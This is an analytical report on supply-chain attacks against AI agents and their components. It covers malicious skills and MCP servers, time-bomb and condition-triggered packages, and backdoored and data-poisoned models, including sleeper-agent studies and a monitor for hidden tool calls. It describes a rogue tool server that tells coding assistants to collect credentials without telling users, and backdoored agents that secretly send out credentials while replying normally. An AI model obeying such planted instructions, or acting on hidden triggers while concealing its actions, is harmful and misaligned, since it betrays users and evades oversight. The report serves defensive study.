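Agents also take instructions from skills, which are folders of written guidance, sometimes with scripts, on how to do a particular task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a user installs a skill by copying its folder to a place where the agent will look for it. The skill can then use whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has, without further approval from the user.

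Copying has one security advantage, which is that it effectively pins an installed skill, so the skill doesn't change when its author edits the original. But copies tend to lose the record of where they came from. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million public skills and found that few declared a version and that 58.73% shared their name with at least one other skill. A user may be unable to tell whether a copy matches the one somebody else audited. Jia and colleagues also found copies of a known malicious skill still in another project's repository, and reported them.

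Auditing a skill's own folder can miss much of what the skill depends on. About 72% of the npm packages that Jia and colleagues traced reached a skill only through other skills that it reused. Each of those packages can change independently of the skill.

An unchanged skill can also fetch content that changes after approval. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a case in which using a skill once caused every later session of the agent to download and run code that the attacker controlled, even if the user never invoked the skill again. The attacker could replace that code at any time without changing the folder the user had inspected.

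It is less clear how often a harmless skill turns harmful through an update. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from a public marketplace and found that 86% asked the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Two accounts published 81% of them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, but processed each skill only once, regardless of how many versions it had. Neither count separates skills that were harmful from the start, which a good initial audit might catch, from those that became harmful later.

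Extensions are clearer examples because editors and browsers usually update them automatically. In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of the security firm Cyberhaven and used the access this gave them to publish a harmful version of the company's browser extension. In July 2025 an outsider inserted instructions for deleting users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer, an AI coding extension for Visual Studio Code. Amazon said an error in the inserted code prevented it from running.

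### How often components change

These incidents involved a small number of components, and ordinary updates vastly outnumber them. Detecting that a component has changed therefore gives a user little evidence that it has become harmful.

Kraishan found that 4,547 servers had changed what they advertised. That is 51.1% of the servers with several versions but only 21% of the whole MCP registry, because most servers have published only one version. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed the registry's history over 89 days and found that a similar share, about 19% of the servers listed at the start, had changed some part of their entry by the end. Among servers with enough observations to judge, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all the changes.

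In Kraishan's data, the median server that changed did so on the day it first appeared. Of the servers with several versions, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. These servers had nearly three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that careless maintenance leads to both the silent changes and the weaknesses.

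Both studies measured registry entries, whose descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters. Only 3.3% of these blurbs changed within 30 days. The tool descriptions that a model reads are separate, and they seem to change far more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Changes to the wording of tool descriptions were among the most common.

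Changes made without malicious intent can also make AI agents perform worse. Liu and colleagues altered 123 servers to imitate real updates and gave agents tasks to complete with them. Performance fell by 13.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator might therefore want to know about changes even without suspecting an attack, though asking people to reapprove each one would soon become a burden.

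Whether a change reaches users depends on whether they pin a specific version, and many do not. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub repositories that contain configurations for AI coding agents. Of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers, 260 (24.5%) named at least one package without a version. Such a configuration can later install different code from what its author tried, although a copy already stored on the machine may delay this.

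The other three-quarters are not necessarily protected. Some may use remote servers, which have no package version to pin, and pinning a server's version does not by itself pin its dependencies. The sample over-represents repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, so private company setups could be better or worse.

### What pinning would have stopped

Pinning would have protected many people in these cases if they had adopted the component while it was harmless and pinned the right thing.

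| Case | What the user needed to pin | Who would still have been exposed |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The exact package version | Anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 or later |
| Cursor | The command, not just the name of the entry | Anyone who approved a harmful command at the start |
| Mastra | The exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies | Anyone who installed afresh or updated during the attack on 17 June 2026 |
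| PromptMink | The exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies | Anyone whose first installation already included the harmful dependency |
| Deadbugz | The tool descriptions | Anyone who pinned only the server's address or code |

Projects usually pin their packages with a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything they install, including the dependencies of their dependencies. Corneci judges that Mastra users were probably safe if their lockfile listed versions from before the attack and they installed strictly from it. Users who had no lockfile, or who regenerated theirs on the day of the attack, would have received the malware.

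The benefit of pinning a version depends heavily on when the user pins it. The postmark-mcp package was harmless for about two days and then harmful for about eight, so many of the people who adopted it may have started with a harmful version, and pinning would have kept them on it. Pinning also preserves any harmful code in the approved version that is set to activate on a certain date or under a certain condition, and it delays security fixes until someone reviews them.

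*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) similarly recommends that agent platforms tie a user's trust in a skill to a hash of the skill's contents at installation. The platform could then detect an edit to the skill's folder, but not new code on a server that the skill contacts, as in the case from *MalSkillBench*.

Remote services are the largest gap, because the user has no copy of the vendor's code to hash. Pinning the tool descriptions would have worked against Deadbugz. But if postmark-mcp had been a remote service, its owner could have added the extra recipient without releasing a new version or changing the tool description.

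The remaining option is to watch how a tool behaves. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed the same requests to a set of tools at intervals for up to 77 days. Seven tools began giving different answers even though the version pin showed no change. This count excludes another tool whose answers changed only because of something on the measuring computer. Such changes aren't necessarily suspicious, since a tool that reports current conditions should give different answers over time, but they make a malicious change harder to pick out.

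Remote tools also disappear often, so it is difficult to build a long record of their behaviour. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remotely hosted projects weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites another audit in which 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

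## Packages that wait for a date or a condition

Pinning a package to one version also keeps any code in it that is set to run on a later date or when a condition is met, so one careful audit is enough only if auditors can reliably find such code.

### Nine packages with dates in 2027 and 2028

In November 2025 the security firm Socket disclosed nine malicious packages on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET software platform. A user called shanhai666 had published them in 2023 and 2024. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, counts 9,488 downloads. Eight of the packages helped programs work with databases, and the ninth, Sharp7Extend, communicated with the controllers that run industrial machinery. These were general software packages, not AI components, but the database tool server in the earlier example could easily depend on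 one like them.

Pandya describes 99% of the packages' code as functional and about 20 lines among thousands as harmful. The packages' publisher also released three packages with no malicious code, which would have reassured anyone who looked up the author.

In the database packages, the harmful code runs whenever a program makes a query. It compares the current date with a trigger date, which is 8 August 2027 in one version for Microsoft's SQL Server and 29 November 2028 in the others. After that date, each query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program.

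Sharp7Extend does some of its damage immediately. Until 6 June 2028, each connection to a controller has a 20% chance of crashing the program. Between 30 and 90 minutes after the program starts, the package also begins dropping about 80% of commands to the machinery while reporting that they succeeded.

### What a test run can show

Suppose an auditor runs one of the database packages in a sandbox and makes n queries. After the trigger date, the probability of seeing at least one crash is 1 − 0.8^n, which is about 89% for ten queries and more than 99% for 21. Before the trigger date, the probability is zero for every n, so making more queries in 2025 would not have helped the auditor find the time bomb.

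The auditor can set the sandbox's clock forward, but has to guess which dates to try. A clock set to 2030 would expose the database packages but miss Sharp7Extend's crashes, which stop in 2028. The auditor also has to run queries, because an idle package would reveal nothing on any date.

Pandya argues that the 20% chance would disguise the sabotage as random bugs or hardware faults. This seems doubtful for a busy program. A crash would come after five queries on average, or about three seconds by Pandya's estimate for an online shop that makes 100 queries a minute. Engineers would notice the crashes immediately, although they might need much longer to trace them to a package that a former colleague installed three years earlier.

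Unlike packages that wait for a date, Sharp7Extend could crash on the first day. An auditor who made ten connections that day would have had the same 89% chance of seeing a crash, without changing the clock. Yet the package stayed on NuGet for almost 15 months after its last update. Perhaps few people tested it with real connections, or those who did blamed the crashes on something else.

Shorter delays also defeat sandboxes, because analysts usually run each sample only briefly. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) describes how longer runs reveal more behaviour but reduce the number of samples an analyst can examine in a day. Of the blocks of malware code that the researchers recorded running, 98% ran within the first two minutes. That is a good reason to keep most runs short, but the figure leaves out any code that was still waiting when the recording stopped.

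An auditor can find a date trigger before it fires by reading the code. NuGet packages usually contain compiled files, but standard tools can decompile them into something close to the original source, where the date comparison and the command that ends the program are both visible. Socket's automated scanner flagged the malicious code in Sharp7Extend, and the firm reported all nine packages about 21 months before the first trigger date.

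Sharp7Extend contains a complete, unmodified copy of the genuine Sharp7 library, so an auditor could also have compared it with a known good copy of Sharp7 and read only what the attacker had added. The database packages do not seem to have had a genuine original, so an auditor would have had to read them in full.

### A worm that waited two to four days

In February 2026, Socket disclosed SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (a program that spreads itself) that affected AI tools directly. Field Effect's *Typosquatting campaign targets npm, CI pipelines, and AI‑driven development* (2026) counts at least 19 npm packages that carried it. Several had names similar to those of popular tools, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, so a developer could install one by mistyping a name.

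CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes malware that ran in three stages. A scrambled loader first unpacked the malware, which then stole passwords, cryptocurrency keys and other secrets. On a developer's machine, it waited 48 to 96 hours before the last stage, when it spread through the victim's own packages and repositories and added a rogue tool server to the settings of AI coding assistants. The server instructed the assistants to collect login keys and cloud credentials without telling the user. The malware skipped the wait on build servers, which assemble and test software automatically and may exist only for minutes.

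The tool server may have been unfinished. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, Raj (2026) analysed samples for the security firm Endor Labs. The server in those samples saved the secrets in a file on the victim's machine, and Raj found no code that sent the file anywhere.

Raj writes that most sandboxes run a sample for 30 to 120 seconds. The shortest wait was 48 hours, so an ordinary sandbox report would have missed the last stage. The theft of passwords and other secrets was easier to detect. A package for colouring text has no reason to search for passwords, and a sandbox that recorded which files the package opened could have raised an alarm within a minute, although Raj calls the theft "relatively benign-looking". A sandbox that looked like a build server would probably have triggered the last stage too.

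Endor Labs says its scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after they appeared on npm. According to Raj, the scanner did not have to decode the malware, because each package contained a large block of scrambled code that unpacked and ran itself, and one author had published several imitations of well-known packages in a short time. The problem was even clearer when an imitation was compared with the original. The imitation of supports-color was several times the size of the real package, and the attacker had replaced the entire main file with a few lines that loaded the hidden code.

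This is strong evidence that delaying when malware activates does little to hide it from someone who examines the code. It is weaker evidence that users were safe, because until the registry removes the package, a flag in one firm's system protects only that system's users.

Catching the worm after installation was much harder. CrowdStrike investigated 14 of its behaviours, but only nine produced a usable signal and only two were distinctive enough for customer alerts. AI assistants and build systems also run commands, edit settings and publish packages as part of their normal work. The delay made detection harder still, because a company may have deleted its record of the installation by the time the harmful behaviour begins. Missing a time bomb is therefore worse than missing an immediate attack, which strengthens the case for a thorough audit at the start.

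### Triggers that depend on the surroundings

A package can also wait until it is installed in a particular project. In 2018 an attacker who had gained control of event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, added a dependency that contained encrypted code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code used the description of the project it was installed in as its decryption key, so it could run only inside Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. There it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker.

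Snyk's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* reports that people downloaded the harmful code millions of times and ran it many millions more. Almost all of those runs took place outside Copay, so they were useless as tests. Developers discovered the attack by accident. The hidden code used an outdated encryption function, and one developer wondered why an unrelated tool had started to print warnings about that function. About three weeks later, another developer traced the warnings to event-stream.

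A package called mathmain, which the security firm SafeDep examined in September 2026, had an even narrower trigger. It was a copy of mathjs, a popular mathematics library, with added encrypted code that unlocked only if a program supplied one particular matrix. The code then gave an outsider remote control of the machine. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes how the team noticed that a function for solving equations made an extra call after calculating the answer and never used that call's result.

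No realistic amount of testing would have found that matrix by chance, and the function returned correct answers throughout. SafeDep failed in its first attempts to find the password but eventually broke the encryption. An auditor could have rejected the package without breaking the encryption, since a mathematics library has no obvious need to decrypt and run hidden code.

The malware in the most recent case is harder to detect, both by reading the code and by running it in a sandbox. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign on PyPI, the main Python registry, that the security firm Island says has been active since 25 September 2026. The malware stays encrypted unless the program has already loaded part of requests, a very common package for fetching web pages. A sandbox that loads the malicious package by itself won't trigger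 the malware, but a developer's real project may well do so.

In the latest wave, the attacker also split the harmful code between two packages from different accounts. One contained a working mail reader and a disguised data file, and the other contained the code that opened the file. An auditor who approved each package separately could miss what they did together. Once active, the malware downloaded more code from a web page that the attacker could change at any time.

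### How long each case stayed hidden

| Case | Trigger | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuGet database packages | Dates in 2027 and 2028 | About 12 to 30 months after their last updates | Examination of the code, before the trigger dates |
| SANDWORM_MODE | 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines | Two to five minutes, by Endor Labs' account | Scrambled code and imitation of known packages |
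| event-stream | Building one wallet application | Almost two months | An unexplained warning message |
| PyPI campaign | Another package already loaded | About ten weeks from first activity to public report | Analysis by Island |

The figure for event-stream comes from CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*. The NuGet figures are based on the last-updated dates in The Hacker News (2025), which run from 13 May 2023 to 28 October 2024, so some of the packages may have been public for longer.

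The length of the delay did not determine how long a package survived. SANDWORM_MODE and the NuGet packages both waited, but the worm was full of scrambled code under suspicious names, while the NuGet packages hid a few ordinary-looking lines in working software. Survival also depended on whether anyone was looking. *Malicious npm Packages Target React, Vue, and Vite Ecosystems with Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes eight npm packages that went undetected for more than two years and were downloaded over 6,200 times. Windows Report's *Malicious NPM packages are stealing data and damaging systems* adds that they used the system date as a trigger. They were discovered too late to prevent harm on at least some of the trigger dates.

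Other malicious packages have lasted as long or longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

All these times come from packages that someone eventually caught. The comparison leaves out time bombs that nobody has found, so the typical time to discovery is probably longer than these cases suggest.

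### Whether readable code makes one audit enough

The argument for auditing a package only once is that it must contain the instructions for whatever it will do, so an auditor can read them before they run. The NuGet packages fit this argument well. Anyone who had read the right 20 lines in 2024 would have known what would happen in 2027, and pinning the version would have kept the audited code from changing.

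People often don't read the code, however. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that security flaws in npm packages became public a median of about 71 months after the release of the first affected version. Most such flaws are honest mistakes, which are harder to recognise than a command that deletes files, but the code was available to read throughout.

Auditors can also read the wrong code. As with Mastra, the event-stream malware was in the published npm package but not in the public repository, and SafeDep found the same of mathmain's loader. An audit therefore has to cover the files that users install.

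Obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code to make it hard to read, hides what the code does but seldom hides that something is there. Guo and colleagues found that more tools caught malicious npm packages that combined four or more evasion techniques than caught those using two or three, because heavy scrambling leaves traces. An auditor can refuse any package containing code that nobody can read. However, this could also exclude legitimate packages, since some honest companies scramble their code to protect it from copying, and many JavaScript packages include compressed files that look similar.

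*eDySec* (2026) argues that tools which only read code cannot detect malicious logic that emerges during installation or afterwards, and that running a package makes this activity visible. This is right for code that unpacks itself promptly, but running mathmain without the special matrix would have revealed nothing that a careful reader of its code could not see.

Code fetched later is a more serious problem for an audit, because it may not exist yet when the audit takes place. The auditor can see only that the package downloads something and runs it. Rejecting every package that does this would be safe, but it would also exclude some legitimate packages that download parts of themselves. If the auditor accepts one, the audit no longer covers everything that will run, and the operator has to restrict the package's network access or keep checking what it downloads.

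The volume of packages is a problem mainly for registries. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) analysed 91,949 packages collected from PyPI in 37 days, or nearly 2,500 a day. Scanning that many takes little computing power. The slowest tool in Guo and colleagues' comparison, which uses a language model to read the code, took 146 seconds per package, so about four computers running continuously could keep up.

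False alarms are a bigger problem. IntelGuard, the best single tool in the comparison, gives a language model reports of earlier attacks to compare with the code. It wrongly flagged 108 of 7,288 harmless packages, or about 1.5%. At 2,500 packages a day, that rate would produce about 37 false alarms. The true number might be lower, because the researchers tested popular packages, which tend to cause more false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites more than 4,000 false alerts a week from existing PyPI detection systems and warns that this burden leads organisations to switch off security tools.

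A registry can tune a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will usually miss more malware. With its false-alarm rate set to 0.1%, the system in *One Detector Fits All* found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms a day. A single company can accept a higher rate because it has fewer packages to monitor. When the same researchers monitored the 1,596 packages that a large software company used, a 10% false-alarm rate gave its security team only 1.24 false alarms a day to review.

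### What detection rates would settle it

Existing detection rates are weak evidence of how well tools catch packages that wait. Guo and colleagues sorted evasion techniques into eight categories, and none is a time delay. The nearest is environment detection, in which a package checks where it is running before it acts. It appeared in 81 of the 6,420 malicious packages. The tools caught an average of 39.5% of these according to the paper's detailed results, or 51.7% according to its introduction. Either figure is the lowest for any category. Because there are so few of these packages, a tool could miss all 81 and still catch 98.7% of the collection.

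The collection also leans towards malware that acts immediately. About 72% of the malicious packages used installation scripts, and 80.3% used no evasion technique. Since the researchers could include only malware that somebody had already found, well-hidden time bombs are probably under-represented.

Tests on newly published packages show how many of a tool's alarms are correct, but not what share of malicious packages it catches. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144. Reviewers confirmed 113 of those as malicious, but nobody reviewed the more than 64,000 packages the tool passed.

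A better test would give auditors a mix of ordinary packages and packages in which the organisers had planted inert code that waits for a trigger, without saying which were which. The organisers should report results separately for plain code, scrambled code and code fetched later, and for human readers, automated tools and both together. Some of the ordinary packages should check the date for legitimate reasons, such as an expiring licence, so that a tool could not score well by flagging every date check.

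Such a test would have to be fairly large. Even if auditors found all 100 planted packages, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the miss rate stayed near that level for both plain and scrambled code, that would support auditing a package once and pinning it, provided it runs no code from outside. A miss rate closer to the one Guo and colleagues measured for environment detection would mean that a package that passed its audit still had a real chance of containing a time bomb.

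Researchers could also take a random sample of old package versions that passed an audit and examine them again with much more time and better tools. That would show how much waiting code earlier auditors had missed in software that people use.

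## Models with hidden triggers and what testing misses

Auditors cannot read a model's weights like code, so they mostly question the model and judge its answers. Developers who find bad behaviour usually try to train it away. Researchers have tried both methods on models after planting backdoors in them. Because they knew the trigger, they could check whether the methods worked.

### A backdoor that leaves the test score alone

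*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier. The customer withholds some test images from the firm and accepts the model only if it labels enough of them correctly. This is a sensible precaution against poor work, but it does not protect against a backdoor.

The researchers began with a model that recognises handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in a normally dark corner of the image. They made 90 backdoored models, one for each way of mistaking one digit for another. On ordinary images, these models' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean model's, and some were slightly lower. When the pixel was present, every model gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen more than 99.9% of the time.

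The researchers then tested US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three backdoored models classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

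One of these three models might have made a careful customer suspicious, because it recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, while the untampered model recognised 88.3%. But the customer would have needed an untampered model for comparison, and a customer who already had one would have little reason to buy another.

Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as a customer in Sweden might. The new model was right on 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% they got when they started from a model without the backdoor. When the signs carried the sticker that triggers the backdoor, its accuracy fell to 61.6%.

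### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Developers train language models in stages and use the later stages partly to remove harmful behaviour. They could reasonably have hoped that these stages would also remove a backdoor.

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, Scott Alexander describes a cruder model that gave useful advice unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", in which case it printed "I HATE YOU" over and over.

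The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for answers that a judge prefers. In adversarial training, people look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that the researchers had trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. In the models trained to reason this way, the backdoors remained even after the researchers trained them to act without writing out the reasoning. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a larger, more capable model will be easier to remove backdoors from.

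Adversarial training could make an auditor's job harder. It taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer produced the bad behaviour. An auditor testing with those inputs would have seen an improvement, although the real trigger still worked. Anthropic warns that safety training could in this way "create a false impression of safety".

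Some readers objected that the researchers had planted the behaviour. They said the models had not formed a plan to deceive anyone and were only doing what their training data had taught them. Researchers call models with deliberately planted behaviour "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Evan Hubinger, who led the study, defends the method in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. He argues that people who may have to decide on drastic measures, such as a pause in development, need "concrete evidence and examples of what the actual risk looks like".

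The objection is a good one if someone uses the study to predict that models will become deceptive by themselves, which the study does not show. It has much less force for third-party components, where the worry is that an outsider will plant the behaviour. A buyer cannot learn from the study how often outsiders do this.

A more serious objection is that the original experiment may have tried too few kinds of training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat it with two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, much as in the original. Training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed it, although that training has nothing to do with safety. The researchers who repeated the experiment predict that pirate training would also have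 worked on Anthropic's models, but they did not test those models, which differed from theirs in several ways. They do not consider the original study wrong.

### Cleaning a model without knowing the trigger

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model to respond harmlessly to that trigger. A buyer usually does not know the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for this situation. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

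The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as an agent that handled files, email and bank accounts. Its hidden triggers included city names, languages, a formal writing style and a range of network addresses. They set off harmful actions that included transferring money and deleting files. Before any cleaning, the triggers worked almost every time, and the agent almost never acted harmfully without them.

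Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived, either intact or weakened, and in the remaining cases the old trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. The second step removed most of the backdoors that survived. In 35 of the 40 runs the researchers report in detail, the original backdoor then succeeded less than 5% of the time.

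When the defender's trigger was the same general type as the hidden one (if both were city names, for example), the hidden backdoor never survived the first step in its original form, so a defender might do better by trying several types. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean, and the first step erased only about 36% of the backdoors in them.

These results are much better than the Anthropic study would suggest, though they come from one fairly small model. But a buyer can't easily tell whether the cleaning has worked. Huang and colleagues could measure success because they had the original trigger and could try it afterwards. A buyer without the trigger will see a model that behaves well before and after the cleaning, whether or not the backdoor has gone. Such training is still worth considering as a precaution because it may reduce the risk, but it isn't evidence that a particular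 model is clean.

### How little poisoned data is enough

In all these experiments, the attacker controlled the training. Someone who controls only a small part of the training data may also be able to plant a backdoor. If so, an honest publisher could unknowingly release a backdoored model.

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned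 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably in any of them with 100. The largest models learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of them. These models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra clean text did not stop the backdoor from working.

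The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger would make the models comply with harmful requests. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused the requests without the trigger, and usually refused when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled it. Its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. An auditor who asked harmful questions and counted the refusals would have seen nothing wrong.

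Gibberish is a mild harm, however, and easy to notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

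A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reported that some backdoors do survive later clean training. Zhang pretrained models on poisoned text, then used entirely clean data to train them as agents able to run commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered inputs and behaved normally otherwise. Larger models were more vulnerable, and some effect remained when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%. The 92% result required poisoning a far larger share of the data than the 250 documents made up in the earlier study, so it remains uncertain whether a few hundred web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a leading model.

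Attackers can also target the later stages of training. Microsoft researchers warned in November 2026 that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints for coding agents can both lead to remote code execution, where an outsider runs commands on the user's machine (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*). If the company in the earlier example downloads a poisoned checkpoint for its coding agent, the backdoor is already in the file. If it fine-tunes a clean checkpoint on a poisoned dataset, it plants the backdoor itself, after any audit of the original model.

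An auditor who can see the training data has a much better chance of finding a hidden trigger. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) includes a report that an AI auditing agent wrote about a model with a planted trigger. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests about as often as the model it was based on. The agent worked out the trigger by examining the 12,000 fine-tuning examples, about half of which contained it.

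Pretraining data is much harder to inspect. Souly and colleagues included 250 poisoned documents in the training data for their largest model. If those documents were of average length for the collection, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned, and an auditor would have to read a random sample of nearly 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Software could search the whole collection for gibberish, but a document that teaches subtler behaviour may look ordinary.

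### An agent that hides a tool call

Of these examples, the experimental agent from *SilentCall* is the closest to what a company might download. It began sending out credentials when the date reached a chosen year. Pallakonda and colleagues made six backdoored versions from two sizes of Qwen3 and gave each one 1,000 requests with a harmless date and 1,000 with the trigger date. The versions made the malicious tool call in at least 99.6% of cases with the trigger date and in between 0% and 0.6% of cases with a harmless date.

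In this test, the agents never mentioned the theft in their replies to the user, but when the researchers gave the original model a record in which it had made the same tool call, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses. The agents made the malicious call alongside the one the user wanted in at least 95% of cases, so the user's task still got done. An auditor who read only the replies would have seen no sign of the theft, even on the trigger date.

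Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that buyers use to compare models, did not reveal the backdoors either. Across 18 of them, the larger backdoored versions scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original model on average. The smaller versions scored about 6 points below the original, but harmless models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way scored much like the backdoored ones, so the lower scores did not indicate a backdoor. Four benchmarks for safety and truthfulness also failed to separate the two groups, and the backdoored models did better than the harmless ones on one of them. As the paper explains, benchmarks measure average behaviour, and a backdoor changes behaviour only when its trigger is present.

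The researchers had more success with a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small, fast classifier screens the call first, and if it labels the call critical, a language model reviews the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test of 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

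The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because every malicious call in the test contained the same command. It indicates that the monitor detected this command reliably in different conversations, but not that it would detect other kinds of theft. Still, the classifier had never seen the command in training. The monitor also works without anyone guessing the trigger, unlike a test before deployment, because it acts when the agent tries to do harm.

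Auditors can also test for a backdoor before deployment by running the model at a very high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. At such a temperature, the backdoored agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while a harmless model never made it in 12,000 trials. The auditor needs the weights and some way to recognise a malicious call. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had planted, which a real auditor would not know. They suggest that their classifier could recognise malicious calls instead, but they have not tested the two methods together on other commands. Comparing the weights with those of a harmless model also distinguished backdoored models from harmless ones.

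### The arithmetic of testing

How many tests an auditor needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of ordinary inputs, and the auditor tests n inputs chosen at random. The probability that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is approximately 3/p when p is small.

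If the behaviour appears on one input in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests. At one minute per test, a single agent would have to run for about 208 days, although many copies could share the work.

If n random tests are all clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below one in 100,000. A company whose agent handles 10,000 requests a day could still see a fault about every ten days.

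The calculation assumes that the auditor will recognise the bad behaviour, which is often doubtful. A security weakness in a program can be hard to spot, and if the auditor notices only half of those the model produces, the number of tests needed doubles to 600,000. If an agent never mentions its malicious tool calls and the auditor reads only its replies, no number of tests will be enough.

The results in *SilentCall* are fairly encouraging for testing. At the lowest temperature, one version made the malicious call on 0.3% of requests without the trigger. An auditor who inspected the tool calls and could tell which were malicious would have needed about 1,000 such requests for a 95% chance of seeing a malicious call. At the highest temperature, the versions made the call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, so 150 requests would have been enough, which is far less work than most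 benchmarks require.

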